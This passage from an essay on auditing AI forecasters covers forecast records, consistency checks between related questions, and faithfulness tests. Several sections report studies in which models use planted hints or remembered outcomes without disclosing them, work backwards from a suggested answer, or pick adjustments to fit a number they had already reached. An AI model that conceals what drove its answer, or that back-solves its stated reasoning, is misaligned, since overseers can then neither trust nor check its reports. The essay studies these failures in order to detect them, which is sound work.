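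The types of question explain part of the disagreement. About two thirds of AuditForecast's Polymarket questions are about whether a price or another quantity will pass a threshold, which suits a statistical model. With GPT-5.4, the format improved the score on Polymarket's cryptocurrency questions from 0.160 to 0.126, but on its sports questions only from 0.254 to 0.252, which is no better than answering 50% every time. The type of question can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because the score also improved from 0.128 to 0.094 on Kalshi's entertainment questions, which are less obviously suited to a formula.

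I suspect the starting point matters more. AuditForecast computes a baseline for each question. Murphy's formula started from the market price if there was one and otherwise from 50%, as it did for nearly half of the 80 questions. Starting from 50% is a severe handicap when one answer is much more likely than the other. For example, some ForecastBench questions are about whether a vaccine for some disease will exist within a few weeks. A model can answer 2% straight away, based on how slowly vaccines develop. The formula, because of its shrinkage, would need four consecutive searches with the most extreme ratings possible to reach 2% from 50%.

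The number of updates also differs. AuditForecast's agent usually merges overlapping factors into a few broad ones, while Murphy's formula updates after every search. Successive searches often turn up the same story. Heavy shrinkage worked best, which suggests that the evidence overlapped or was exaggerated. Murphy's formula did better when the model rating the new results could also see summaries of the earlier ones, but this closed only part of the gap.

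The systems also differ in how they get their ratios. Murphy's raters judged whole batches of search results, which averaged about 7,600 characters before he tried summarising them. Most of such a batch would read the same whether or not the event was coming, so the two ratings may barely reflect the part that matters. Some results were also hard to rate at all. If a data tool reports that a share has a 41% chance of rising, it makes little sense to ask how typical that report is of a world in which the share rises. Murphy also tried asking the model directly for a log ratio, much as Edwards had asked people for ratios, but the answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign.

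AuditForecast's agent, by contrast, can choose multipliers that produce a total it finds sensible. This freedom permits back-solving, but it may also be part of why the system does well. Removing it might therefore reduce accuracy, though neither experiment tests this.

The system from Chen and colleagues has a language model judge each item of evidence without seeing the running total or the other evidence. The model describes in words how strongly the item supports each outcome, and fixed rules turn those descriptions into likelihoods. The system can ask the model about the same item several times and give the item less weight if the answers differ. It also keeps only one item from each group that shares a source. Given the same evidence, the system did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration than a single prompt containing all of it.

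So judging evidence in isolation doesn't have to make a forecast less accurate. But Chen and colleagues compared their system with a forecast made in one pass, which is probably easier to beat than Murphy's running estimate. Their benchmark also includes tasks where the system has to find an existing answer on the web. Evidence for an existing answer is often decisive, so it is easier to combine than evidence about the future.

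To determine how the format affects accuracy, researchers would have to test AuditForecast's multipliers, Chen and colleagues' likelihoods and Murphy's running estimate on the same questions, with the same model and search results. Until then, the case for requiring a calculation is strongest for questions with a computable baseline and a few distinct adjustments. For questions that depend on a long series of news reports, a developer could ask the model for its own estimate as well as the calculated one, save both and see which scores better. Any question on which the two estimates differ widely would also be worth investigating.

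### Training

Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on records of agents researching past events, and it forecast later events more accurately than the original model. Training on examples of forecasting research can therefore improve a forecaster, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to write base rates and adjustments.

Other training methods reward a model for accurate probabilities. According to Murphy's review of this work, Turtel and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, and its Brier score was 27% better than that of a 235-billion-parameter model without this training. Rewarding the final probability doesn't require the earlier steps to be right, so a model could become more accurate while its stated adjustments stayed as unreliable as before. Auzina and colleagues come closer to training the steps, with a reward that depends on how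 the model's belief changes along the way.

### Where AI forecasters stand

On 20 April 2026, superforecasters still led the ForecastBench leaderboard that Murphy reproduces. Their median forecast scored 70.9 on a version of the Brier Index adjusted for question difficulty, and the best AI system scored 67.9. Since then, the best AI systems seem to have roughly caught up, judging by the Forecasting Research Institute's July ranking and the summer's Metaculus contest.

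Elaborate formats can't explain much of that. In April, Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.8, a tenth of a point behind the leader, using a single prompt that included the crowd's forecast and no search. Small differences mean little because the systems had answered different sets of questions, but the result shows that a model can score well with a good starting number.

Evidence on whether AI can beat prediction markets is mixed. All 12 models that Ye and colleagues tested did worse than Polymarket prices. The best model had a Brier score of 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market. These scores are high because most of the questions have more than two possible answers. AuditForecast beat Polymarket prices, but under different conditions. Ye and colleagues chose events that stayed open for more than a week and had steady trading, and they gave their agents only a news archive. AuditForecast's agents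 forecast at most a week ahead and could search the live web, where they might have seen market prices.

A market price is a strong baseline, but an auditor can learn very little from it. Even Murphy's full system, which had the price, beat it on market questions by only 2.3 points on the Brier Index, a gap that could be due to chance. A forecast record that starts from a market price of 33% correctly identifies the number's source, but the reader can't see which past cases or facts the traders had in mind.

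## Checking a written forecast before the outcome is known

People who act on a forecast usually have to do so before they learn the outcome. A hospital manager who sees a 33% chance that the price bill will pass by June may have to decide in March whether to prepare for it. By then the outcome can't help, but the manager can still check the forecast record. These steps run from cheap to expensive:

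1. Recompute the baseline from the stated inputs. For the hospital bill, that means dividing 30 by 150.
2. Recompute the combination. Convert the baseline to odds, multiply by each odds multiplier and convert back.
3. Open the sources. Each figure should be there, refer to the right period and have existed when the forecaster used it.
4. Look for double counting, both between adjustments and between each adjustment and the baseline. Remove any suspect adjustment and note how far the forecast moves.
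5. Try another reference class or model that a reasonable forecaster could have chosen.
6. Repeat the run from scratch, including with a reworded question.

The first two steps need only the record and a calculator, and the last needs access to the forecaster.

Cao and colleagues print three complete records from AuditForecast, covering a share price, a baseball game and a singer's streams. The recalculated figures below are mine.

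| Question | Stated baseline | Recalculated | Stated forecast | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple closes above $300 | 23.6% | 23.6% | 19% | 19% |
| Seattle beats St. Louis | 47% | 34% | 56% | 43% |
| Olivia Dean passes 206 million streams | 72% | not possible | 74% | not possible |

All three records pass step 2, because each final forecast follows from the stated baseline and multipliers. A program that only redid the last multiplication would approve all three, even though the baseball and streaming records have problems in their baselines.

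### Apple above $300

AuditForecast's agent made three adjustments to its Apple baseline. It multiplied the odds by 0.85 because futures on the main share indexes had fallen overnight, by 0.78 because Apple had repeatedly risen above $300 during the day without staying there, and by 1.12 because of strong results and a share buyback. Together, these adjustments lowered the odds from 0.308 to 0.229, which is a probability of 19%.

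The agents that forecast this question disagreed about Apple's quarterly results, which can be checked against the sources. Apple (2026) reported revenue of $111.2 billion, earnings of $2.01 per share and a new buyback of up to $100 billion, which matches AuditForecast's record. The narrative agent that gave $113 billion and $2.00 got both figures wrong, and nobody can tell how much that affected its forecast of 45%. In AuditForecast's record, the results affect only the last multiplier. Removing it lowers the forecast from 19% to 17%, so a mistake in the results could hardly change the forecast.

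The futures adjustment is more likely to be a problem, because the baseline may already include it. The agent took its share price of $296.71 at 1:08 a.m., about an hour after it took the futures prices. Apple had closed at $297.84 the day before. S&P 500 futures were down 0.30%, and the agent noted that Apple tends to move 1.06 times as much as the market. That implies a price of about $296.89, so the fall in futures would explain most of the drop to the quoted price. Without the futures adjustment, the forecast is 21%. An auditor could instead keep the adjustment and start from the previous day's close, which gives 26%. Part of the adjustment could be legitimate, because overnight trading is thin and the quote may have lagged behind the futures.

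The evidence for the 0.78 is also weaker than it looks. Apple traded above $300 on four recent days and closed above it on only one. The agent's own model treats the price as a random walk, so once the price reaches $300 during the day, it is equally likely to close above or below it. Under that model, the chance of at most one close above $300 in four such days is 31%.

For step 5, the obvious change is the shape of the distribution. Daily share returns tend to have more tiny moves and more very large ones than a normal distribution. Student's *t* with four degrees of freedom has that shape, and with the same standard deviation it gives a baseline of 18% instead of 24%, and a forecast of 14% after all three adjustments. Changing the shape matters more than the choice between the two volatility figures.

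With the agent's own baseline, the forecast stays between 17% and 26% whichever of the three adjustments you keep or drop. The three narrative agents gave 43%, 45% and 75%. I would trust the record as evidence that the chance was well below 50%, but not as a basis for choosing between 19% and 24%.

### Seattle against St. Louis

Seattle had won 11 games and lost 15, and St. Louis had won 14 and lost 10. The recorded formula divides Seattle's odds by St. Louis's, and (11 ÷ 15) ÷ (14 ÷ 10) gives odds of 0.52, or a 34% chance that Seattle wins. The agent reported 47% after pulling both teams' win rates toward 50%, but it did not state how far it had pulled them.

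One way to do this is to add imaginary games to each team's record, half of them wins, much as Laplace's rule adds imaginary cases. A baseline of 47% requires adding roughly 100 games per team, about four times as many as either had played. Adding many games makes sense because baseball records in April are mostly luck. Paine, in *How to Predict MLB Records From Early Results*, recommends adding about 67, the number at which talent and luck contribute equally to the differences between teams' records. With 67 added games, Seattle's baseline is 46% and the final forecast is 55%, only a point below the agent's 56%.

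The missing step probably did little harm, although the record fails the first check. A reader who corrected the arithmetic would replace a reasonable forecast of 56% with a worse one of 43%. When a baseline can't be reproduced, it makes sense to ask the forecaster for the missing step before correcting anything. Here, one line giving the number of imaginary games would have supplied it.

The other inputs are accurate. Associated Press' *Mariners visit the Cardinals to begin 3-game series* gives the same records for both teams, at home and away, and the same figures for the starting pitchers. It also gives betting odds of −161 for Seattle and +135 for St. Louis, so a bettor risks $161 to win $100 on Seattle, or $100 to win $135 on St. Louis. These odds imply probabilities of 61.7% and 42.6%, which add up to 104% because of the bookmaker's margin. Scaling them to 100% gives Seattle 59%. This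 is some support for the agent's 56%, provided the agent didn't get its number from the betting odds.

The adjustment for playing away, a multiplier of 0.90, involves slight double counting. The agent based it partly on Seattle's road record of one win and eight losses, but those eight losses are already among the 15 in the baseline. This hardly matters because the adjustment is small. If home teams win 53% of games between equal sides, home advantage alone would justify a multiplier of 0.89.

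An auditor with limited time should look at the multiplier of 1.60 for Seattle's pitcher, George Kirby, because it alone makes Seattle the favourite. Kirby had allowed 2.97 earned runs per nine innings, compared with 4.05 for Andre Pallante of St. Louis. Those averages, like the teams' records, come from the first month of the season, but the agent mentions shrinking only the records. With Paine's 67 games and a multiplier of 1.3 for the pitcher, the game would be about even.

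Step 5 could also start from Paine's article. He points out that preseason betting lines and computer projections are a better starting point than assuming every team is average. If forecasters had expected Seattle to be good, its baseline should be higher than 46%, which might explain why bookmakers favoured it more strongly than the agent did.

### Olivia Dean's streams

The agent put the ratio of total streams to Spotify streams at 1.45 to 1.55, but the 72% baseline depends on a spread around that ratio that the agent did not state.

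Passing the threshold takes a ratio of at least 1.38. If the ratio follows a normal distribution around 1.5, its standard deviation determines the baseline:

| Standard deviation of the ratio | Baseline | Forecast after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 74% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 68% |

The stated range fits the first row most naturally, since 1.45 and 1.55 are each one standard deviation from 1.5. The agent may have had good reasons to be less certain, but a reader cannot judge them.

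The record also gives no source for the ratio, only that it is typical "for an artist with this profile", a reference class whose members it doesn't list. The agent could have looked up ten singers of similar popularity and counted how many had a ratio above 1.38. If nine of them did, Laplace's rule would give (9 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 83%. The agent also multiplied a single day's Spotify figure by seven to estimate the weekly total. That figure was from 30 April, the last day of the week in question, so the agent could have looked for the earlier days' totals.

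The only adjustment is a multiplier of 1.12 for momentum from radio play, awards and a song that had passed a billion streams. Much of that publicity would already have raised the Spotify figure in the baseline, though the agent argued that it might also add streams on other services. Removing the adjustment lowers the forecast by only two points, so an auditor's time is better spent on the ratio.

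### Repeating and rewording the question

Cao and colleagues print only one run for each of these questions, so nobody can apply step 6 from the records alone. Someone with access to the forecaster can compare several runs part by part. If one run of the streaming question assumed a ratio of 1.5 and another assumed 1.3, the auditor would know which input to research. Two runs can also reach the same total from different parts, for example if one combines a low baseline with large upward adjustments and the other combines a high baseline with smaller ones.

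Getting the same answer every time is weak evidence that it is right. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave models the past 60 daily returns of a share and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs, but its answers to related questions still contradicted one another. Agents that search the web can vary in more ways, so repeating the run should reveal more about them.

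Rewording the question is a harder test. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked o1-mini, an early reasoning model, pairs of questions with the same meaning but different wording. In more than half of the pairs, the two probabilities differed by more than the researchers' tolerance, which is about the gap between 50% and 60%.

Irrelevant remarks can also change the answers. Andrews and Sarkar added notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as a mention of having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less consistent with one another. A note in which the requester said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70% was among those that reduced consistency most. An auditor who reruns a question should therefore leave out their own opinion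 of the answer.

### Questions whose answers must agree

Probabilities have to follow certain rules whatever happens in the world, so an auditor can ask related questions and check the answers against each other. For the hospital bill:

- An event and its opposite must add up to 100%. If the bill has a 33% chance of passing, it has a 67% chance of not passing.
- An event can't be more likely than another event that it guarantees. Passing by April can't be more likely than passing by June.
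- The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. If the hospital association has a 30% chance of dropping its opposition, and the bill would then have a 60% chance, the chance of both is 18%.
- The overall probability is the weighted average of the conditional ones. If the bill's chance is 20% when the association keeps up its opposition, its overall chance must be 32%.

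Paleka and colleagues tested ten such rules on 2024 models, putting each question to the model separately. They measured violations by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's answers, whatever the outcome. For an event with probability *p* and its opposite with probability *q*, the guaranteed profit is

−2 × ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The measure is zero when the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. Answers of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for a violation. If a model gave the hospital bill a 33% chance of passing and a 77% chance of failing, the score would be 0.013, a violation. The same gap scores higher near 0% and 100%. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but their score is more than five times as high as that of 50% and 60%.

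The table shows how often o1-mini broke five of the rules, and how strongly violations of each rule correlated with the Brier score across the forecasters tested. A positive correlation means forecasters with larger violations tended to be less accurate. In each cell, the first figure is for questions from forecasting sites and the second is for questions that a model wrote from news articles.

| Rule | Broken by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
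|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Same question reworded | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Event and one it guarantees | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Joint and conditional probabilities | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Weighted average | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

The rule linking joint and conditional probabilities was the best guide to accuracy. The simplest rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to one, correlated with accuracy in opposite directions on the two sets of questions, so passing it is little reason for confidence. The correlations come from a small number of forecasters, and they may partly reflect general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. But errors on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, so the conditional check seems to add some information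 beyond general ability.

Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o-mini that answered related questions and adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the targeted rules, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass every rule in the table except the one linking joint and conditional probabilities. Consistency checks are therefore more useful for finding suspicious forecasts than as a training target.

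### How large the contradictions are

Andrews and Sarkar also used guaranteed profit, but checked a set of related answers together. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked 14 questions about these ranges and their combinations, each in a separate conversation. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave 40% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise and 81.67% for either one. The first two add up to 78.33%, which is 3.34 points less than the third. Spreading that gap evenly over the three answers changes each by 1.11 points, and the guaranteed profit is 1.11 cents per dollar staked.

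The guaranteed profit always equals the largest change any single answer would need if someone changed the set as little as possible to make it consistent. By that measure, GPT-OSS-120B was off by an average of 0.2 percentage points and Mistral Small 3.2 by 20. The other 13 models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between.

A contradiction of 0.2 points is too small to affect most decisions, but one of 20 points makes a forecast nearly useless. The Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more consistent models were generally more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). Some models may have seen the period's share prices during training, which could distort their measured accuracy.

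GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when questions linked two stocks or several days. It also became less consistent when Andrews and Sarkar told it to count how many past returns fell in each range, use those proportions as starting estimates and then apply its judgment, which is close to what a forecast record requires. Its answers became more consistent when they supplied the counts themselves. I suspect the model counted differently in different conversations. If so, the remedy is to count once in code and reuse the result.

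Asking all 14 questions in one conversation removed almost all the contradictions, so it is a good way to get a coherent set of forecasts. An auditor should ask the questions separately, though, because in one conversation the model can make its answers consistent without having a sound estimate for any of them.

These checks are most valuable for distant events, because nobody will know the outcome for years. When Andrews and Sarkar asked the same model about a single day's return 2, 5 and 10 years ahead, the average contradiction was 0.7 to 0.8 points, more than three times the figure for the next day's return. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Long-range forecasts can pass every such check and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

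### Comparing records

An auditor can also use forecast records to find the source of a contradiction. Suppose the forecaster answers "Will the hospital bill fail?" in a separate run. The forecaster should start from 120 failures out of 150, which is odds of 4 to 1, and halve the odds for the chair's support, because evidence that doubles the odds of passing must halve the odds of failing. That gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. If the second record has the same counts but a multiplier of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the chance of failure becomes 74%, and the forecasts for passing and failing add up to 107%. The baselines agree, so the problem is how the forecaster judged the chair's support.

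Similar questions should also have similar base rates and adjustments unless the forecaster records a reason for the difference. If two nearly identical price bills get base rates of 21% and 8%, the forecaster has probably switched reference classes. Cao and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency in AuditForecast's share forecasts. For questions that resolved on 22 April 2026, the agent adjusted for a ceasefire involving Iran in only about half of its forecasts, although its search summaries often mentioned the news. The ceasefire was news for the whole market, so the agent should have given a reason for leaving it out of the other forecasts. An auditor could have spotted the gap on the day by listing the adjustments side by side.

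An auditor can create a false contradiction by pairing questions that look like opposites but have different deadlines or resolution rules, so that both events could happen, or neither. Paleka and colleagues used one model to write the related questions and another to reject sets that didn't have the intended logical relationship. For a handful of questions, reading the resolution rules yourself is safer.

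### Whether readers catch the errors

An auditable forecast helps only if someone notices its errors. The closest experiment is *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), which let people exchange up to 25 messages with an AI assistant while they made forecasts. The 991 participants, recruited online in November 2023, predicted six quantities, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December.

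One group used GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to start from reference classes and base rates, adjust for the case and avoid overconfidence. A second group used the same model with instructions to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group used a much weaker model that did not give forecasts. The table shows the errors, scaled so that the six questions are comparable. The second and fourth rows leave out a question about Bitcoin's computing power, which some participants seem to have confused with its price.

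| Error | Control | Careful assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Individuals, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group median, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The careful assistant improved individual forecasts by 24% and the biased one by 28%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Without the Bitcoin question, the careful assistant improved them by 41% and the biased one by 29%, and that difference was significant. Schoenegger and colleagues decided on the second analysis after seeing the data, so it needs replication.

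Participants could have improved by copying a poor number from the biased assistant, because people who know nothing about a subject can be wrong by even more. Their improvement therefore doesn't prove that they saw through the bad advice and kept the useful parts. When the researchers asked the biased assistant directly, its answers were 471% too high on refugees and migrants and 322% too high on the number of AI papers. The careful assistant missed by 20% and 55%.

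The group medians suggest that some of the assistant's bias affected people's forecasts. A few wild guesses barely affect a median, so an assistant can't improve it much by preventing them, but the median will move if many people make the same mistake. Without the Bitcoin question, the median error with the biased assistant was nearly twice that of the control group. With the question included, the group using the biased assistant had the best median, so this evidence is fragile too.

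The design can't show how carefully participants read the advice. Nobody asked them to look for errors, and their accuracy scores don't show whether they noticed any. To find out whether people checked the advice or just copied it, researchers would need to compare each person's forecast with the numbers in their conversation. The control group's assistant was a weaker model and also gave no numerical forecasts, so either difference could explain the improvement. No group worked without an AI. The assistants are now three years old, and they gave advice in conversation rather than in a fixed record.

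Evidence on human review from radiology is also discouraging. Schoenegger and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and colleagues in which combining human and AI judgment did not improve diagnoses.

Models can review records too. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort AuditForecast's baselines by method and data source, and people validated the results. But sorting records is easier than finding errors in them, and GPT-5.4 had also written the forecasts it was sorting. A reviewing model that tends to make the same errors as the forecasting model may accept an unsupported ratio or an overly large multiplier. Using a different model for the review reduces that risk, and ordinary code can handle the arithmetic.

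Before relying on a reviewer, whether a person or a model, a developer can mix records with known faults into the review and count how many the reviewer finds. The baseball record would make a good test because a reviewer who recomputes only the final odds will approve it. A good reviewer will report that the baseline doesn't follow from the formula and ask how many imaginary games the agent added.

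## Testing whether the stated steps produced the final number

The checks described so far (redoing the arithmetic, opening the sources and asking related questions) can show that a forecast record is consistent with the final number, but not that the record played a part in producing it. If the record did cause the number, a different record would lead to a different number.

In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) separate these two standards with a toy problem. They trained small models on chains of arithmetic such as 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96 (the numbers wrap around at 97). A model that prints this chain is consistent, whether or not it used the 18 to get the answer. To test for causation, a researcher replaces the 18 with, say, 40. A model that uses the middle step will then answer 21, while a model that works straight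 from the original problem will still answer 96.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes the same point about full-sized language models: the transcript alone can't show whether an answer needed its reasoning trace, so finding out takes an experiment. Studies that count what forecasters mention therefore can't answer that question. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) sorted 1,456 explanations of football forecasts by whether they mentioned factors like betting odds or injuries, and warns that mentioning a factor doesn't show that it influenced the forecast. The same caution applies to *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), which marks whether a model's reasoning refers to a base rate.

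### What code guarantees

If ordinary code, rather than the model, multiplies the baseline odds by the odds multipliers and publishes the result, the final number is guaranteed to follow from those inputs. In Cao and colleagues' AuditForecast, the agent runs the calculation but then enters the final probability itself, so the two could differ. A developer can prevent this by ignoring the agent's entry and recomputing the forecast from the baseline and multipliers.

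The multiplication doesn't prevent back-solving, because a single free multiplier can turn any baseline into any forecast. Suppose a model's forecast for the hospital bill was fixed at 33% before the steps were written. Reaching it from the base rate of 20% takes an odds multiplier of 2. Reaching it from the 7.5% rate for the opposed bills takes a multiplier of 6.2, which a reader would probably question. But three multipliers of 1.83 have almost the same combined effect, and each looks modest. A long list of modest adjustments in the same direction is therefore a reason to check for back-solving as well as double counting.

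Placing the base rate and adjustments before the final number doesn't ensure that the model used them to calculate it. A reasoning model can write thousands of words before it fills in the first field, and it may have reached a final number by then.

### Planted hints and edited reasoning

Two studies from 2023 introduced the methods that most later tests use. Turpin and colleagues planted cues in the prompt, for example by arranging multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. The cues shifted the models' answers but did not appear in their explanations. Lanham and colleagues instead edited the reasoning, cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed.

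In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted hints in questions for reasoning models and found that the models often used a hint without disclosing it. In another Anthropic study that year, Lindsey and colleagues examined a model's internal computation on a maths problem that came with a suggested answer. The model worked backwards from that answer, choosing an intermediate result that would lead to it. A forecasting model would be doing the same thing if it picked a multiplier to make its final probability match a market price.

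*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) lists nine studies in which planted cues changed answers without appearing in the reasoning. According to the review in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), reasoning models seem to disclose such cues more often than other models, but still far from always.

A forecast can also depend on something the model remembers but doesn't state. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to forecast events that had happened before their training data ended, using only what someone could have known before January 2023. If the models had ignored what they knew, they would have done no better on these questions than on events after their training. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores.

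When the models reasoned first, more than 98% of their traces contained no reference to later events, but the gap remained. It was larger for the three reasoning models (0.097) than for the other six (0.067), even though a slightly smaller share of the reasoning models' traces referred to later events.

The older questions may have been easier, so Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although DeepSeek was slightly worse on questions whose outcomes neither model could have known. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that memory improved DeepSeek's forecasts. A forecast record could disguise a remembered outcome just as well, with a respectable base rate and multipliers that happen to lead to the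 right answer. A clean record therefore doesn't rule out memory when a forecaster is tested on past events.

### Removing one article at a time

The most direct evidence about forecasters comes from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a study of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Eternis trained for forecasting. Each prompt contained a question, such as which court would hold a rapper's first hearing, and usually some news articles. The model wrote a reasoning trace, a short answer and its estimate of the probability that the answer was correct.

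The researchers removed one article at a time from 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons with the original prompts. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the stated probabilities. Removing the article changed the average by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases (35%).

To see whether the reasoning had changed too, they measured how similar the traces were in their words and character sequences. Traces vary even when the prompt stays the same, so they counted a change only if the traces with and without the article differed more than the original traces differed from one another. The reasoning showed no such change in 107 of the 460 cases (23%). Across all the comparisons, the size of the change in the probability correlated only weakly with the size of the change in the reasoning (rank correlation 0.22).

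The 23% is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. It may be too high because some of the 460 changes were probably due to chance. If the model's stated probability has a standard deviation of 6 points from run to run, two averages of three runs will differ by more than 5 points about 31% of the time, even if the article made no difference. Sarfati and colleagues say they wanted to make a comparison with ordinary sampling variation, but they give no figure for it with these results.

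It may also be too low. When removing an article doesn't affect the reasoning, random variation will still push the similarity measure above the threshold about half the time, so the true share of unchanged traces could be nearer 46%.

The measure also doesn't reflect whether the changed text was important. It counts replacing "likely" with "almost certain" as a small change and restating the same argument in new words as a large one. The probability refers to the model's own answer, so if removing an article makes the model switch from one court to another with the same confidence, the experiment records no change in the forecast.

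A forecast record would make this test more precise, because the researcher could compare two numbers instead of judging whether two passages of prose are similar. The Apple record lists a multiplier of 1.12 for good results and a share buyback, so removing those articles should lower the forecast from 19% to about 17%. If the forecaster reruns the question without them and answers 10%, the articles affected the forecast more than the multiplier of 1.12 indicates.

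### Adding a false article

Sarfati and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 write a misleading article for each of 489 questions and added it to the prompt. They then used another Claude call to judge whether the reasoning cited the article and whether it accepted, weighed or rejected it.

On 81% of the questions, the forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it openly. On another 15%, it mentioned the article but did not adopt its evidence. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 12 questions, or 2.9% of those where the article influenced it. The forecaster was therefore good at disclosing the article's influence, but its judgment was poor because it accepted nearly any plausible article.

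The 2.9% and the 23% aren't comparable, because the first depends on whether the model cited an article in at least one of three runs, and the second on whether the wording of its reasoning changed. Still, I expect the model to disclose the influence of planted articles more reliably than that of real ones. A false article usually contradicts the others, so the model has to discuss it, whereas a real article may repeat what three others say and make the model slightly more confident without the model needing to mention it. If so, readers can trust a trace more when it names a striking piece of evidence than when it leaves out an ordinary one.

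Citing an article also doesn't show how much it changed the forecast. The trace may contain one sentence about the hospital association's lobbying, whether that lobbying moved the forecast by 2 points or by 20.

### Answering before reasoning

In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues used a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. They inserted an empty reasoning section after the question, which forced the model to answer at once, and compared these answers with its normal ones.

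The stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test set. The immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of those questions. On two sets of more recent news questions, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.78, and the answers matched on 64% and 56%. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set. When the immediate answer was wrong, the reasoned answer was correct 4% of the time and was the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

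This model seems to form most of its forecast before the written reasoning starts. The reasoning could still be accurate, since the model may consider the same facts once internally and again in writing. But if a model would give 33% with or without a forecast record, the record can't have produced that number.

An auditor can run a simple version of this check by giving the model the question and the search results, asking for an immediate probability, and then asking for a full record in a separate conversation. A match on one question means little. If the forecasts match on a hundred questions, while the baselines vary widely and the multipliers always make up the difference, the model is probably choosing the multipliers to fit a number it had already reached.

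Reasoning can also push a forecast further in the direction it already leaned. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a judge model estimate the forecaster's belief from the start of its output and again from the end. They then regressed the change on the starting belief:

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant

For a rational forecaster, *M* should be zero, because anyone who can predict that they will soon be more confident should be more confident already. With an *M* of 0.1, a model that starts at 80% will on average move 6 points further up than one that starts at 20%. He et al. found positive scores across many models and prompts, with forecasting among the worst-affected areas. Higher scores also went with less accurate forecasts, which is evidence against harmless explanations for a positive score, such as a first statement that was too cautious.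 The scores depend on how well the judge model infers beliefs from text.

### Reading the model's internal state

Researchers with access to a language model's internals can examine its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, as well as its written output. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from those activations without changing the model. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the forecaster's answer would be correct.

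The main probe was better calibrated than the model's own stated probabilities. When the model's stated probability was 93%, its answer was right about 70% of the time, and when it was 75%, the answer was right 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 points for the stated probabilities and 4.4 points for the probe. The probe was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Probes also improved calibration on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

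The researchers then used a probe to look for undisclosed influence. In 1,792 cases where they removed or added an article, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability 84% of the time. In the 107 cases where the forecast changed but the reasoning didn't, the two still moved in the same direction 79% of the time, and the probe's estimate moved by 6.5 points on average.

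Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, partly because changes in its output had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in the forecast, compared with 0.22 for changes in the reasoning. I think this comparison unfairly favors the probe, because the probe produces a probability, which naturally tracks another probability, while the measure of reasoning only captures how much the wording changed. It would be fairer to delete the final number from each trace, have another model estimate the forecast from the remaining text, and see how well that estimate tracks the changes in the forecast.

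If the probe reads activations from the same runs that produced the stated probabilities, a run that is more confident by chance will raise both the probe's estimate and the stated probability. A probe for correctness also can't show an auditor which article, base rate or multiplier caused a change.

These results may not carry over to the strongest current forecasters, which are far larger and whose activations are mostly private. The models in these experiments also wrote free-form reasoning, so we can't infer from the results how often a forecast record with a counted base rate would be unfaithful.

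### When a trace is more informative

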